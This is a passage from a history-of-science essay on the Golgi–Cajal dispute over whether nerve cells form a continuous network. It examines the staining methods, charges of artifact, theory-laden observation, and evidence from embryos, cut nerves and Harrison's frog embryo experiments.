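where n is the refractive index of the material around the fibres and the other symbols are those of the resolution limit. For the objective that Bentivoglio and colleagues used, with green light and a refractive index of about 1.5, the depth is 1.5 × 550 / 0.65², or about 2 micrometres. A section 150 micrometres thick therefore contains some 75 such slices. Fibres above and below the slice in focus do not disappear but remain as dark, blurred streaks across it.

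A draughtsman then has to combine all the slices on one sheet of paper. Bentivoglio and colleagues did something similar by computer when they reconstructed two neurons from Golgi's slides. They took 250 images at steps of 0.3 micrometres, covering a depth of about 75 micrometres, and kept the darkest value at each point. This shows whole dendrites very well, but two fibres 50 micrometres apart in depth will appear to meet if one lies above the other.

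Overlapping fibres explain why Golgi might lose track of a fibre more easily than they explain why he would report a network. By refocusing the microscope, an observer can tell that two fibres are at different depths if they are more than a few micrometres apart. Golgi was good at this and followed dendrites to their tips through very thick sections. Overlap also doesn't explain why he drew no merged network in the 1870s, when the fibres in his sections must have crossed too.

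The surviving slides help only a little. Golgi's laboratory left 38, while Cajal left about 1,500 of the nervous system, about 800 of them made with the black reaction. Thirteen of Golgi's slides are of the cerebellum, but only one is labelled, and most contain fragments of tissue with a lot of stray precipitate. Bentivoglio and colleagues found Purkinje cells well filled with stain in some fields. They also saw bundles of axons in the white matter converge on a meshwork, and they think Golgi lost track of separate fibres in places like this.

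That is good evidence that his method produced tangles that look like nets. It is weaker evidence about the disputed network, because Golgi drew that network in the granular layer, not in the white matter. No surviving slide can be confidently matched to the figures of 1906.

### Theory-ladenness

Another explanation is that Golgi saw a network because he expected one. Philosophers call an observation theory-laden when what observers report seeing depends on what they already believe. The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson made the idea well known in his 1958 book *Patterns of Discovery*, which begins with two biologists looking at the same stained slide. One sees a clot left by poor staining, while the other sees a cell organ, the Golgi body. Golgi had discovered this structure in 1898, and Mazzarello and colleagues recount that biologists argued until the mid-1950s over whether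 it was an artifact.

Hanson's more famous example has the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn. The same light reaches their eyes, but Tycho, who holds that the earth stands still, sees the sun climb, while Kepler sees the horizon roll away from a stationary sun. Hanson argued that theory is already part of what each man sees, and he rejected the obvious reply that they see the same thing and then interpret it differently. Interpreting is something people do, often slowly and with effort, and Tycho does not first see a neutral disc and then work out that it is moving.

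The usual account is that Golgi and Cajal looked at much the same things but interpreted them differently, a view of observation that Hanson rejected. *Cell Specialization*, from the Marine Biological Laboratory in Massachusetts, gives this account. The philosopher of science Sergio Daniel Barberis is closer to Hanson. He argues that two people who share an experimental practice need not perceive alike, and that incompatible conceptual schemes best explain why Golgi and Cajal saw different things, even under identical experimental conditions. His examples are dendritic spines and the star-shaped cells of the cerebellum.

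The phrase "identical experimental conditions" makes either view hard to apply to the cerebellum. A fair test would need reports from both Golgi and Cajal on the same slide, but their drawings come from different slides, made in different ways.

### Differences in material and in drawing

Cajal's papers on the cerebellum from 1888 to 1890 are on birds, and he used both immature and mature tissue. Fewer fibres should cross below the Purkinje cells in a young cerebellum, so the brush at the bottom of a basket should be easier to see. The ages of Golgi's animals are often unknown. He mentions young birds in the lecture when he discusses dendrites, but gives no age or species for the network, and he does not state the age of every specimen in his 1885 book.

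By 1906 the stains differed as well. Cajal based his main cerebellar figure on his reduced silver method, not the black reaction. Reduced silver darkens the neurofibrils, fine threads inside nerve cells, in many cells at once, so it is far more likely than the black reaction to show a basket and the cell it surrounds in the same section.

Golgi drew with a camera lucida, a microscope attachment that lets the observer see the specimen and the paper together and trace the image. Cajal used one too, but he also drew freehand, and he described his main cerebellar figure as "semi-schematic". The black reaction rarely fills both cells in a contact, so to show a circuit he had little choice but to combine cells from several preparations and decide where each fibre ended. The figure shows his conclusion clearly, but a reader cannot use it to check the observations behind it.

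Golgi's use of colour varied between drawings. Keener's *The First Neuron Drawings, 1870s* describes Golgi's 1875 drawing of a dog's olfactory bulb. In the coloured version, the nerve fibres are black, while the glia and the outline of a blood vessel are red. The journal printed the drawing in black and white, so its readers could not see this distinction. In his later plates of the cerebral cortex and hippocampus, Golgi used red for the beginning of the axon instead. A reader who compares only the published plates may mistake some of these choices for differences in what Golgi and Cajal saw.

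The spines are a better test of Barberis's view, because Golgi's own slides of them survive. Bentivoglio and colleagues found spines in these slides, on Purkinje cells and on some cells of the cerebral cortex, although they had to focus carefully. Golgi did not describe spines in 1885, and he first drew them in 1901, without comment. Bentivoglio and colleagues suggest that he feared artifacts, which is understandable given the amount of precipitate in his sections. In the lecture he objected that he had found similar projections on glia and on axons. An alternative explanation is his theory that dendrites mainly feed the cell, since projections that might receive signals would have no obvious use there.

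Fear of artifacts seems the better explanation, because Golgi could later draw the spines without giving up any of his beliefs about dendrites. If so, his belief about how far to trust the stain did affect what he reported. Hanson's two biologists disagree about the Golgi body in the same way, and their disagreement doesn't depend on a theory of the whole brain.

### What each man wanted to find

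Golgi had a theory of the whole brain, and a network suited it. Many physiologists of his time assigned separate functions to sharply bounded areas of the cortex. Golgi accepted only territories in which fibres of one kind predominate and which shade into the territories around them. He also held that the function of a nervous centre depends on the organs at the outer ends of its fibres, not on the centre's own structure. If so, one would expect similar, widely connected tissue everywhere, and Golgi described his network as present throughout the grey matter with small local differences.

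Golgi also gave the network a specific role in the spinal cord. He thought that outgoing motor fibres connect directly with nerve cells, while incoming sensory fibres break up in the network and reach the cells only through it. His second example was the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, where the axons of a row of small cells and a bundle of fibres from elsewhere both branch into a zone between them. He took this as a sign that the whole row acts as a group.

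It is hard to tell whether Golgi's views on brain function led him to his views on anatomy. He presented the anatomy as his starting point, arguing that axons branch so widely that one fibre may connect with an enormous number of cells in distant places, and that sharp boundaries between functions were therefore anatomically implausible. The branching was real, and he had discovered much of it himself. Bentivoglio and colleagues think that his belief in the joint action of large groups of cells supported the idea of a network, so the influence may have run in both directions.

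The history-of-science magazine Distillations puts more weight on Golgi's character, arguing that his rigid nature hindered him. That may explain why he did not change his mind, but a rigid man could as easily have clung to the idea of separate cells. Golgi also did not accept every observation that would have helped his case. Apáthy had reported neurofibrils passing from one cell to another in worms. Golgi said that this should destroy the neuron theory, but declined to apply the finding to vertebrates.

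Cajal, too, came to his slides with a theory in mind. He learned the black reaction at about the time that His and Forel were arguing for independent cells, and he looked for such cells in his own preparations. In the Nobel lecture he argued that nature had created the baskets to secure and enlarge the contacts between cells, and that they would be "incomprehensible within the hypothesis of continuity". This argument from purpose persuades only someone who already accepts that the fibres end in the baskets. He also said that he had met no fact against his view in twenty-five years. Other anatomists had reported fusions, but Cajal answered that these, if not illusions, were accidents or perhaps deformities, and that they had almost no weight beside the countless free endings. By this reasoning, he could have gone on believing in separate cells even if a few of the fusions had been genuine.

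Cajal thought his opponents were the ones misled by an appealing idea. He said the idea of a continuous network had "the prestige of unity and of simplicity" and attracted even the calmest minds, whereas nature is often more complicated. The remark is shrewd about Golgi, but Cajal's own picture, in which every fibre has its proper target and every impulse runs one way, was also attractive for its order.

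Cajal did, however, draw at least one structure that conflicted with his own general rule. He held that axon branches make contact with cell bodies and dendrites, but the brush at the bottom of the basket surrounds an axon. Sotelo counts it among the first exceptions to the law of dynamic polarization that Cajal accepted. In the lecture, Cajal stated the rule without exception, but a few pages later he described the baskets tapering to their point.

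Golgi's handling of the baskets in 1906 is harder to excuse. In the 1880s, thick sections and an erratic stain could have led any careful anatomist to lose the basket fibres below the Purkinje cells. By 1906 Cajal could cite methylene blue and the neurofibril stains as well as the black reaction, and other anatomists had confirmed the baskets. Golgi also knew the reduced silver method. Two slides of rabbit cortex from his laboratory have "Cajal" on the label, and in his lecture he praised the method's results as the finest on the structure of nerve cells. None of his surviving slides with this stain is of the cerebellum, so he may never have used it to look at a basket. But he had the means to check, and he answered Cajal's claim only with his own drawings, while telling his audience that he had verified where the fibres went.

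## What other stains showed and the charges of artifact on both sides

By 1906 anatomists had several stains besides the black reaction. Some worked by quite different chemistry, so they could check one against another, but each side tended to trust its own stain and blame the other's.

### Methylene blue and the neurofibril stains

The German physician Paul Ehrlich introduced methylene blue in 1881 as a stain for bacteria. In 1886 he injected it into the blood vessels of living animals and found that it coloured their peripheral nerve fibres (DeFelipe, 2015, *The dendritic spine story*). The dye thus reaches the nerve before any fixative does, and it works without crystals growing inside the cell. The pictures looked much like those of the black reaction, but the colour did not hold up well in later processing. In 1895 the physiologist Albrecht Bethe made it last by fixing it with ammonium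 molybdate, and the Russian histologist Alexander Dogiel adapted the method to thin, fresh slices of brain.

The mercury variant that Cox published in 1891 is much closer to the black reaction. He put potassium dichromate and mercuric chloride into one bath. Both methods use dichromate and fill a few whole cells with metal, so Cox's variant is a poor check on errors that come from the dichromate or from the way the metal fills cells.

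Neurofibril stains colour fine threads inside the cell and leave its outline clear. The threads themselves were not a discovery of these stains. Max Schultze and others had already seen them more or less clearly, as the Swedish anatomist Gustaf Retzius points out in *Zur Frage von der Struktur des Protoplasmas der Nervenzellen*. István Apáthy, a Hungarian zoologist, stained them with gold. Bethe and the Italian Arturo Donaggio used dyes, after first treating the tissue with a mordant, a substance that binds dye to it. Max Bielschowsky and Cajal used silver, but in a different way from Golgi. In the black reaction silver remains an ion, locked into a salt. In their methods a developer gives it an electron and turns it into metal:

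Ag⁺ + e⁻ → Ag

*Comparison of histological procedures and antigenicity of human post-mortem brains* describes a present-day version of Bielschowsky's stain that resembles developing a photograph. Sections spend 20 minutes at 40 °C in 10 per cent silver nitrate, another 20 minutes in the same solution with ammonia added, and one minute in a developer containing formaldehyde. Sodium thiosulfate, which photographers use as a fixer, then removes the unused silver. Cajal's reduced silver method, from 1903, turns the fibrils a transparent brown and works on thick sections and on very young animals.

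| Method | Source of the colour | What it shows | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black reaction | Silver chromate | Outlines of a few cells | Myelinated axons, most neighbouring cells |
| Cox | Mercury deposit | Outlines of a few cells | Most neighbouring cells |
| Methylene blue | Dye, in living or fresh tissue | Outlines of cells and fibres | Fine detail, if the colour is pale |
| Bethe, Donaggio | Dye bound by a mordant | Fibrils inside cells | Cell surfaces |
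| Bielschowsky, Cajal | Metallic silver | Fibrils inside many cells and some axon endings | Cell surfaces, endings without fibrils |

A neurofibril stain leaves the cell membrane colourless, so an observer has to judge where a cell ends from where its fibrils end. This can lead to errors that favour the neuron doctrine. In many axon endings the fibrils form a ring some way inside the membrane, so reduced silver shows a clear space between the ring and the next cell that is much wider than the real synaptic cleft.

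### Dendritic spines

In his first paper using the black reaction, in 1888, Cajal described the dendrites of Purkinje cells in birds as covered with "thorns or short spines". He had at first taken them for a rough precipitate of silver, but he changed his mind because he kept finding them, even where the rest of the tissue had stained delicately. Two years later he reported them on the pyramidal cells of the cerebral cortex. In 1892 he proposed that thin axon fibres lie in the gaps between the spines and pass on their impulses there by contact. Part of his case for contact therefore depended on the spines being real and not silver crystals.

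*The discovery of dendritic spines by Cajal* (Yuste, 2015) reports that several established anatomists, including Kölliker, Dogiel, Golgi and a histologist named Meyer, saw dendritic spines but attributed them to fixation or to silver lying outside the cell, and drew smooth dendrites. Kölliker, who had done much to make Cajal's work known, still took this view in his 1896 textbook. The suspicion was reasonable, because stray precipitate was common and only the black reaction and Cox's variant showed spines at that time. Cajal himself dismissed as artifacts the swellings that others saw along dendrites.

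In 1895 Meyer looked for spines with methylene blue, which seemed a good test because it leaves no silver chromate behind, and reported that he could not confirm them. Cajal repeated Meyer's procedure and found that it stained dendrites too faintly for spines to be visible. He then modified the procedure along the lines of Dogiel and Bethe, and in 1896 he reported dendrites with blue spines. Soukhanoff and others later saw spines with methylene blue too.

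Cajal found spines on the same parts of the dendrites in every animal he examined, and never on the cell body, the first stretch of the axon or the thick base of a dendrite. It is hard to see why crystals would form in that pattern. A sceptic could still object that Cajal had adjusted the method until it gave the answer he wanted, and that molybdate might leave a deposit of its own, though two unrelated deposits would be unlikely to settle in the same places.

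Yuste lists further arguments Cajal collected that the spines were real: under a strong lens they did not look like crystals, some had a visible neck, and neurofibril stains showed them. DeFelipe, however, reports that in 1933 Cajal argued that these stains never show the spines of pyramidal or Purkinje cells. The two statements conflict, and by then Cajal needed the second because his critics had changed their argument.

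Cajal's opponents now mostly accepted that dendritic spines were real, but disputed what they were. Golgi drew them in 1901 but attached no importance to them. Bethe drew them in 1903 much as Cajal did, but thought each was the start of a network that filled the space between the cells. Hans Held, an anatomist in Leipzig, thought they were the ends of axons, partly stained or broken off, which had fused with the dendrite. Cajal replied that they could not be axon endings, because neurofibril stains colour the finest axon endings but never the spines.

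This reply is weaker than it looks, because reduced silver stains hardly any axon endings in the cerebral cortex, where they lack the ring of fibrils. A spine could therefore have been an axon ending and still have remained unstained. Cajal had pointed out much the same mistake by Meyer, who took a stain's failure to show something as evidence without first checking that the stain could show it.

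DeFelipe thinks the methylene blue results settled the question of whether spines were real. Yuste thinks acceptance came more slowly, though Retzius, Ludwig Edinger and others did come to accept them. Cajal evidently did not consider the matter closed. Two days before he died in October 1934, he wrote to his former pupil Rafael Lorente de Nó that these were "genuine spines ending in a ball". As late as 1942, the American anatomist David Bodian treated spines as axon endings stuck to the dendrite.

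In 1959 the English anatomist George Gray published electron micrographs showing that dendritic spines receive synapses. In 1977 Alfonso Fairén and colleagues replaced the silver chromate in Golgi-stained cells with fine gold particles, which left the interior of the cell visible in an electron microscope. Anatomists could then find a spine with Golgi's stain and see the synapse on that same spine.

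### Apáthy's worms

The neurofibril stains gave opponents of the neuron doctrine better evidence than the black reaction had. In 1897 Apáthy described fibrils that ran from one nerve cell into another in leeches and earthworms. In the gut of *Pontobdella*, a marine leech, he found them joining the branches of neighbouring cells, according to Gibson's *A Morphological Study of Interneuronal Connections* (1935). Apáthy held that the fibrils conduct the impulse, which would mean that impulses in these animals could pass from cell to cell along a continuous path.

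Some defenders of the doctrine answered that Apáthy's findings would change little. *Progress in Medicine*, a review column of February 1899, summarises an article in which Barker argued that many of the findings were old and that Waldeyer's account of the nervous system could survive even if the rest were true. Sherrington went further and allowed that many invertebrate nerve cells might really be continuous, and he noted that in several of these animals nobody had demonstrated the one-way conduction found in vertebrate spinal reflexes.

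Golgi admired Apáthy's preparations, but in his Nobel lecture he declined to use them against the neuron theory because he found nothing in them that justified extending the results from worms to vertebrates. He also doubted that the fibrils Bethe and Donaggio had stained in vertebrates were the same structures as Apáthy's. This was scrupulous, since it meant giving up the clearest evidence of fusion anyone had reported.

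Decades later, two studies found separate cells in other invertebrates. In 1927, Emil Bozler watched living nerve cells in the jellyfish *Rhizostoma*. He saw fibrils inside them and very fine fibres at their ends, which lay against neighbouring cells without joining them. His result is especially useful because no stain or fixative could have produced it. In 1932, Enrico Sereni and John Young cut nerves in cephalopods, the group that includes squid and octopus, and concluded from the way the endings degenerated that the cells were separate. The two studies made it less likely that Apáthy's fusions were general among invertebrates, but they didn't test the fusions he reported, because neither used leeches or earthworms.

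### Bethe's fibrils and Jäderholm's charge

Bethe applied similar ideas to vertebrates. He described fibrils that passed through the cell body from one dendrite to another without branching or joining. On this view, the cell body was only a place where separate conductors crossed, and the fibril replaced the neuron as the working unit. He thought a fine net on the cells' surfaces connected them by joining the axon endings outside to the fibrils inside.

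Cajal answered him in an article of July 1907, which *The Renaissance of the Neuron Doctrine* (Partsalis, Blazquez and Triarhou, 2013) translates. He maintained that the fibrils do join in a mesh inside the cell, and that Bethe's stain had coloured only the thicker ones. He also pointed to nerve endings on muscle, where the fibrils form loops. If fibrils alone carried the impulse, it would run round the loop and back to the cell it came from without reaching the muscle. Cajal had also shown in Stockholm that the fibrils were not stable, since they thickened and merged in hibernating lizards and changed in a young rabbit kept for six hours at 10 degrees.

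The loop argument is good against Bethe's strict version, in which only the fibril conducts. The argument from instability is weaker, because a conductor can change shape and still conduct.

Bethe let Cajal study his original slides. With better lenses, Cajal found that the surface net and the inner fibrils lay one above the other but did not join. He also found that the axon endings had stained too faintly to see or not at all, and concluded that Bethe had mistaken the surface net for them. Golgi, who had described this net, agreed with Cajal that it was not the nervous network. He thought it was a sheath, probably made partly of keratin.

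Golgi quoted the histologist Jäderholm, who held that the networks inside the cell "must be considered as artefacts produced by an agglutination phenomenon", meaning that separate fibrils had clumped together during preparation. Jäderholm added that the plasma could coagulate into a net and take up the stain. He thought this happened most often with Donaggio's method, much less often with Cajal's, and very rarely with Bethe's and Bielschowsky's.

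Golgi aimed the quotation mainly at Donaggio, but the ranking was awkward for Cajal too. Donaggio and Cajal both reported a mesh, while Bethe, whose stain Jäderholm rated among the safest, reported separate threads. Cajal explained the difference by saying that Bethe's stain missed the thin links, whereas Jäderholm said the other stains had glued the threads together. Either error would produce the same difference between the slides, and another stain applied to dead, fixed tissue could not easily show which had occurred.

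Bozler's observations of living cells showed that fibrils exist before staining, but not whether vertebrate fibrils form a mesh. A single filament is about 10 nanometres thick, so light microscopists were looking at bundles and could not tell whether two bundles had joined or merely lay side by side. The answer mattered less to the neuron doctrine than the heated argument suggests, because a mesh inside one cell is compatible with a complete boundary around it, and Cajal believed in both.

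### Held's fusions

Held studied the point where an axon ends on another cell, which mattered most to the dispute. In 1897 he described small swellings on the surfaces of nerve cells and called them end-feet. Leopold Auerbach confirmed them, and anatomists later called them boutons. In young animals, Held could see a line between the ending and the cell beneath it, because the line refracted light more strongly than the protoplasm on either side. He could not find this line in adults and concluded that the ending and the cell had fused.

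Held had described the late fusion that Golgi said nobody could exclude, which directly challenged Cajal's reliance on young tissue. The summary in *Progress in Medicine* nevertheless counts Held's work as support for the neuron doctrine, apparently because the cells began as separate units and he could still tell them apart by small particles in their protoplasm. By 1905 Held also described fibrils that continued from the end-foot into the cell. Auerbach, who had earlier reported a hair-sharp line between the end-foot and the cell, adopted Held's view.

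The lack of a visible line between two nerve cells is poor evidence that they have fused. The synaptic cleft is too narrow to see with a light microscope, and a line that depends on differences in refraction could fade as the tissue matured even if both membranes remained intact. Fibrils running continuously from one cell into the next would have been better evidence if other anatomists had been able to see them reliably.

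In a footnote to his lecture, Cajal called the fusions reported by Held and two others "anatomical hypotheses based on the observation of accidental images". He had looked for them with the stains of Bethe, Simarro, Donaggio and Bielschowsky as well as his own, and found none as clear as the free endings. Judging fusions by their clarity favoured his view, because these stains leave the membranes colourless and can make separate cells look further apart than they are.

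Held and Cajal also examined each other's most convincing slides. George Bartelmez, an American anatomist whom Gibson quotes, wrote that each came away "certain that his own view was correct". Differences in animals or staining might explain why Golgi and Cajal disagreed, but not why Held and Cajal did, since they had looked at the same slides.

Bartelmez and Normand Hoerr ran a more useful test in 1933. They chose the Mauthner cell of a catfish, a giant neuron on which some axons end in large clubs, and used a stain designed for mitochondria, the small bodies that supply a cell with energy. The endings stained scarlet and the surface net bright blue. They saw a sharp boundary between each ending and the dendrite, and no filaments crossed it.

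Bartelmez also investigated how Bielschowsky's method could go wrong. The result depended above all on how long the tissue stayed in the silver, and treating the tissue with ammoniacal alcohol beforehand left a film of silver on the surface that gave false pictures. He suspected that solvents for myelin had created the "cement" that some anatomists saw between endings and cells. This suspicion applied to Cajal as well as Held, because Cajal believed in such a cement. Bartelmez's work made wide fusions at these endings very unlikely, but it could have missed bridges too small for a light microscope, so Gibson goes too far in calling it irrefutable.

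### The charges and their tests

Researchers also commonly accused their rivals of using incomplete stains. Donaggio blamed the confusion over networks on Cajal's imperfect stain. Bielschowsky said that methods showing only boutons had stained the tissue incompletely. In 1925, Ballantyne attributed both the boutons and the surface nets to the use of single-eyepiece microscopes.

| Who made the charge | Against what | Supposed cause | Independent test | Outcome |
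|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kölliker, Golgi | Cajal's spines | Silver deposits | Methylene blue | Charge failed |
| Bethe | Held's end-feet | Surface net broken up by fixatives | Cutting the axons | Charge failed |
| Tiegs | Boutons | The microtome knife | Cutting the axons | Charge failed |
| Jäderholm | Meshes inside cells | Clumping and coagulation | Only other stains on fixed tissue | Undecided |
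| Cajal | Bethe's separate fibrils | Incomplete staining | Only other stains on fixed tissue | Undecided |
| Cajal | Held's fusions | Accidental images | A mitochondrial stain | Supported in one type of cell |
| Cajal's supporters | Held's and Auerbach's dense covering of endings | Tissue processing | Electron microscopy | Charge failed |

Oscar Tiegs, who revived the case for continuity in 1926, studied the spinal cords of newborn and young cats, rabbits and guinea pigs and could not stain any boutons. He concluded that boutons did not exist and that cutting the tissue had produced the ones others saw. But when Ebbe Hoff stained cats of different ages in 1932, the youngest in which he found boutons were 21 days old, so Tiegs had done much of his work on animals too young to show them.

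Hoff also cut the sensory roots that enter the spinal cord. Within a day the boutons had swollen, and by the sixth day they had disappeared. If the knife had produced the boutons, they would have appeared in these animals too. To check whether ordinary decay could explain the change, he kept a piece of removed cord in warm saline for 24 hours. Its boutons broke into granules without swelling.

Cajal's supporters were wrong about the last charge in the table. Held and Auerbach had drawn motor neurons almost covered with endings, but reduced silver showed only a scattering, and many believers in the neuron doctrine blamed the difference on bad processing. Young, who had worked with Sereni on cephalopods, was one of them. In 1956 he and Ralph Wyckoff published electron micrographs of motor neurons in the spinal cord that showed endings as dense as Held and Auerbach had drawn. Reduced silver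 had missed most of them because it stains fibrils, and only some endings contain a ring of these.

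## Evidence from embryos, cut nerves and tissue culture

A light microscope could not show, with any stain, whether two neurons fused where they met, but it could easily show which cell a fibre grew from in an embryo, or what remained of a nerve a week after it was cut. Anatomists had begun to argue from such evidence before Cajal took up the black reaction, and it did not depend on what they thought they saw where neurons met.

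### His's embryos

Wilhelm His studied the nervous system in human embryos, when it has hardly any fibres to tangle. In the embryos he stained with haematoxylin for his 1886 report, it was still a mass of independent cells, as Bock recounts. He called the young nerve cells neuroblasts. In his account, each one puts out an extension, the future axon, which lengthens until it reaches its destination. Until it arrives, the extension must end freely. He concluded that a nerve fibre can act on a part of the body without being continuous with it.

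This work supports the claim that each neuron develops from one embryonic cell. But His had only dead embryos of different ages, and he inferred growth by putting them in order. Cajal admired him, but in a 1907 article, translated by Partsalis and colleagues, he wrote that His and Forel had proposed their idea "without proof". Saying so served Cajal's interests, since he went on to credit his own free endings with supplying the proof.

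In his Nobel lecture, Golgi said that neuroblasts looked independent under ordinary stains, but that the black reaction revealed surprisingly complex structures in chick embryos from the fourth day of incubation. He suggested that anatomists might have thought the cells were independent only because they could not yet demonstrate the connections. Even if the cells began separate, he added, nobody could show that they stayed separate. He cited as a warning a layer of the skin whose cells had seemed independent until anatomists using better methods saw bundles of fibrils running between them.

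Golgi was right that a separate origin does not prove lasting separation, and no study of embryos could have met that objection. Skeletal muscle fibres, for example, form when separate embryonic cells fuse. The rest of his argument is weaker. In the chick, he described a filament that he could follow from a cell body to the primitive muscle, which is what His would have expected. The skin was also a poor example, because electron microscopists later found that the fibrils stop at the membrane of each cell.

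Ramón y Cajal repeated the work on chick embryos with his reduced silver method, which colours their nerve fibres from about the sixtieth hour of incubation. Each young axon ended in a swelling, the growth cone, which he had already found with the black reaction. Reduced silver darkened only a brush of fibrils in the middle of the cone, while the black reaction also showed the sheets and spines around the fibrils. An artifact of one stain would be unlikely to appear in the same place with the other.

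### What dies after a cut

In 1850 the English physiologist Augustus Waller cut nerves supplying the frog's tongue. The part beyond the cut broke down, while the part still attached to its cells survived. The rule that a fibre dies when it is cut off from its cell body became known as Waller's law, and is the main support for the claim that a neuron is a nutritional unit.

Forel used degeneration to look for the boundaries of cells. He had learned the technique in Munich from Bernhard von Gudden, who cut bundles of nerve fibres and then looked for the parts of the brain that wasted away. Forel reasoned that in a continuous network the damage should have spread beyond the cells with cut fibres. It had not, so he concluded that each cell touches the next without being continuous with it.

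Golgi called Waller's law "completely worthless" as proof that neurons are independent rather than closely connected through his network. He thought degeneration reflected a general effect on wide areas of the nervous system.

He was right about a nerve in the leg. His network lay in the grey matter, so a cut in the leg separates the far part of the fibre from both the network and its own cell body, and both theories predict that it will die. Forel's argument also assumes that damage spreads wherever protoplasm is continuous, but a neighbouring cell with its own nucleus might survive the loss of a branch even if the two cells had fused. Damage can also cross a gap between cells. When an animal loses an eye, uncut neurons in the brain's visual relay shrink.

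A cut nearer the spinal cord is a better test. Golgi held that sensory fibres enter the cord and break up in the network, which connects them with cells there. If those connections were fusions, a sensory fibre severed just outside the cord would still be continuous with living cells at its inner end, and by Waller's law it should survive. But when Hoff cut the sensory roots of cats, the endings inside the cord disappeared, although he had not cut the neurons they lay on.

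A defender of fusion could reply that the joining threads were too thin to nourish the rest of the fibre. Golgi could also have returned to his view that the threads might only touch, but then he could not have defended fusion. His objection therefore holds for nerves in the limbs but is much weaker for fibres inside the brain and spinal cord.

### The cell-chain theory

Outside the brain and spinal cord, nerve fibres run inside rows of sheath cells, now called Schwann cells. Theodor Schwann had suggested in 1839 that such a chain of cells produces the fibre, and Balfour, Dohrn, Apáthy and Bethe later supported versions of the idea. Cajal called it the catenary theory, from the Latin word for a chain. As he summarised it in 1907, it made two claims:

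- In the embryo, a row of cells between the spinal cord and the nerve's destination fuses, and the axon forms inside it. What remains of the cells becomes the sheath.
- After a cut, the sheath cells in the far stump multiply, line up and make new fibres without help from the spinal cord.

If this were true, many cells would form each axon, and the claims about one embryonic origin and one cell in the adult would both be false. However, the theory does not require a nervous network, because a chain of cells could produce a fibre that ends freely. Golgi did not use it against the neuron doctrine. He told his Stockholm audience that Aldo Perroncito, working in Golgi's laboratory, had found that new fibres always come from old ones still connected with their cells.

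The best evidence for the theory came from experiments in which Bethe and others cut a nerve and placed an obstacle between the stumps. Three or four months later, the far stump often contained new fibres, although nobody could see anything joining it to the near one. Cajal admitted that until 1903 most published work on regeneration and nerve development was inspired by this theory. Even van Gehuchten, his ally on dynamic polarization, came to think that several cells might form an axon together.

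### Regrowing nerves

Ramón y Cajal cut the sciatic nerve, the main nerve of the leg, in rabbits, dogs and cats a few weeks old, and killed the animals three days later. Using a reduced silver stain, he followed single fibres from the old growth into the new in the central stump, the part of the nerve still attached to the spinal cord. The old stretch of each fibre had a normal myelin sheath. The new stretch was thinner and paler and had no myelin. It grew into the scar, often branched, and ended in a ball that resembled the growth cone of an embryonic nerve fibre.

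The timing also counted against the chain theory. Perroncito saw the first sprouts at the beginning of the second day and Cajal saw them a little later, in both cases before the sheath cells multiply and form the bands in which the new fibres were supposed to arise. In the far stump Cajal found fibres that branched as they went, with the balls at their tips always pointing away from the spinal cord. There was no reason to expect this pattern in fibres that had formed on the spot.

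He and the Romanian neurologist Gheorghe Marinesco then examined the scar in nerves where an obstacle had kept the stumps apart. They found many fine fibres scattered through muscle and connective tissue that joined the stumps, sometimes by very long detours. Bethe's side had looked for such fibres with osmic acid, which colours new fibres only once they have acquired myelin. Meyer had made the same mistake with dendritic spines, relying on a stain that could fail to show them.

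In July 1907 Cajal reported that Dohrn had abandoned the theory after studying stingray embryos, and that Bethe now accepted that the fibres in the far stump might come from the central one. Cajal was not neutral, but he named the people who had changed their minds, so readers could check his account.

Golgi accepted that new fibres grow from the centre but denied that this proves each fibre comes from a single cell. He argued that nerve fibres, including motor fibres, have complicated connections through their collaterals inside the brain and spinal cord, so any one fibre might come from several cells. This is a fair criticism of the regrowth experiments, because Cajal had traced the new growth back into an old fibre but not as far as a cell body.

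But Golgi's own anatomy weakens the objection. In the same lecture he said that a motor fibre continues into the axon of one cell, and he showed a spinal cord cell whose axon leaves through a motor root. Collaterals might connect that cell with many others, but that is no reason to think the others helped to form the fibre.

### Harrison's operations on frog embryos

The American embryologist Ross Harrison thought that comparing normal embryos of different ages would not settle how nerves form, because each side interpreted the same stages in its own way. He proposed instead to remove each suspected source of the nerve fibres in turn.

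Besides the chain theory and outgrowth from a single cell, Harrison had to consider the German physiologist Victor Hensen's proposal that embryonic cells remain joined by fine bridges of protoplasm after they divide. Hensen thought that the bridges that carry impulses then turn into nerve fibres and the rest disappear. Partsalis and colleagues attribute the chain theory to Hensen, but Harrison treated it as separate from Hensen's proposal. Hensen's idea was harder to reconcile with the neuron doctrine, since it would make nerve cells continuous from the start.

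The three accounts lead to different expectations:

| Account of growth | Without sheath cells | Without motor nerve cells | Nerve tissue alone in a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of cells | No fibres | Motor fibres form | No bare fibres |
| Bridges between cells | Fibres form | Uncertain | No fibres beyond the tissue |
| Outgrowth from one cell | Fibres form | No motor fibres | Fibres grow into the clot |

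The entry is "uncertain" because, as Harrison acknowledged, Hensen's supporters could also explain why a nerve failed to form without the nerve cell. They allowed that the cell might influence the bridges.

Harrison (1906), in *Further Experiments on the Development of Peripheral Nerves*, describes operations on frog embryos about 3 millimetres long, which do not yet have visible nerves. He first cut a thin strip from the back, which removed the source of the sheath cells and of the sensory ganglia. The motor nerves still developed, but as bare fibres, some of which reached the lowest part of the belly muscles, as far as these nerves extend in an adult. *The growth and histogenesis of the cerebro-spinal nerves in mammals* also reports small bundles without sheath cells, running for nearly half a millimetre in normal pig embryos.

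Harrison then tried the reverse operation. He removed the lower half of the spinal cord, which contains the motor cells, and let the upper half heal back into place with the source of the sheath cells intact. Counting each side of an animal separately, he had ten cases. In seven, sensory nerves grew in the belly wall but motor nerves did not. Two had some motor nerves, because he had left some motor cells behind. In the last case neither kind grew, which he blamed on poor healing. He wanted more cases before calling the conclusion certain, since it rested on the absence of motor nerves.

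To test Hensen's bridge theory, he cut out the spinal cord and allowed loose embryonic tissue to fill the gap. Fibres from the brain grew down through this tissue, although they normally run inside the cord. In other embryos he placed a piece of cord under the skin of the belly, and nerves grew out of it in directions that no normal nerve takes.

The strongest evidence on the other side came from the German anatomist Hermann Braus, who transplanted limb buds from tadpoles without a nervous system onto normal tadpoles. No nerves grew into these limbs, so he concluded that a limb must contribute something to its own nerve fibres. Harrison repeated the experiment with wood frogs and toads, and reports in *Embryonic Transplantation and Development of the Nervous System* (1908) that the limbs usually acquired normal nerves. But the fibres had all grown through living tissue, and Harrison conceded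 that the tissue might have contributed to them.

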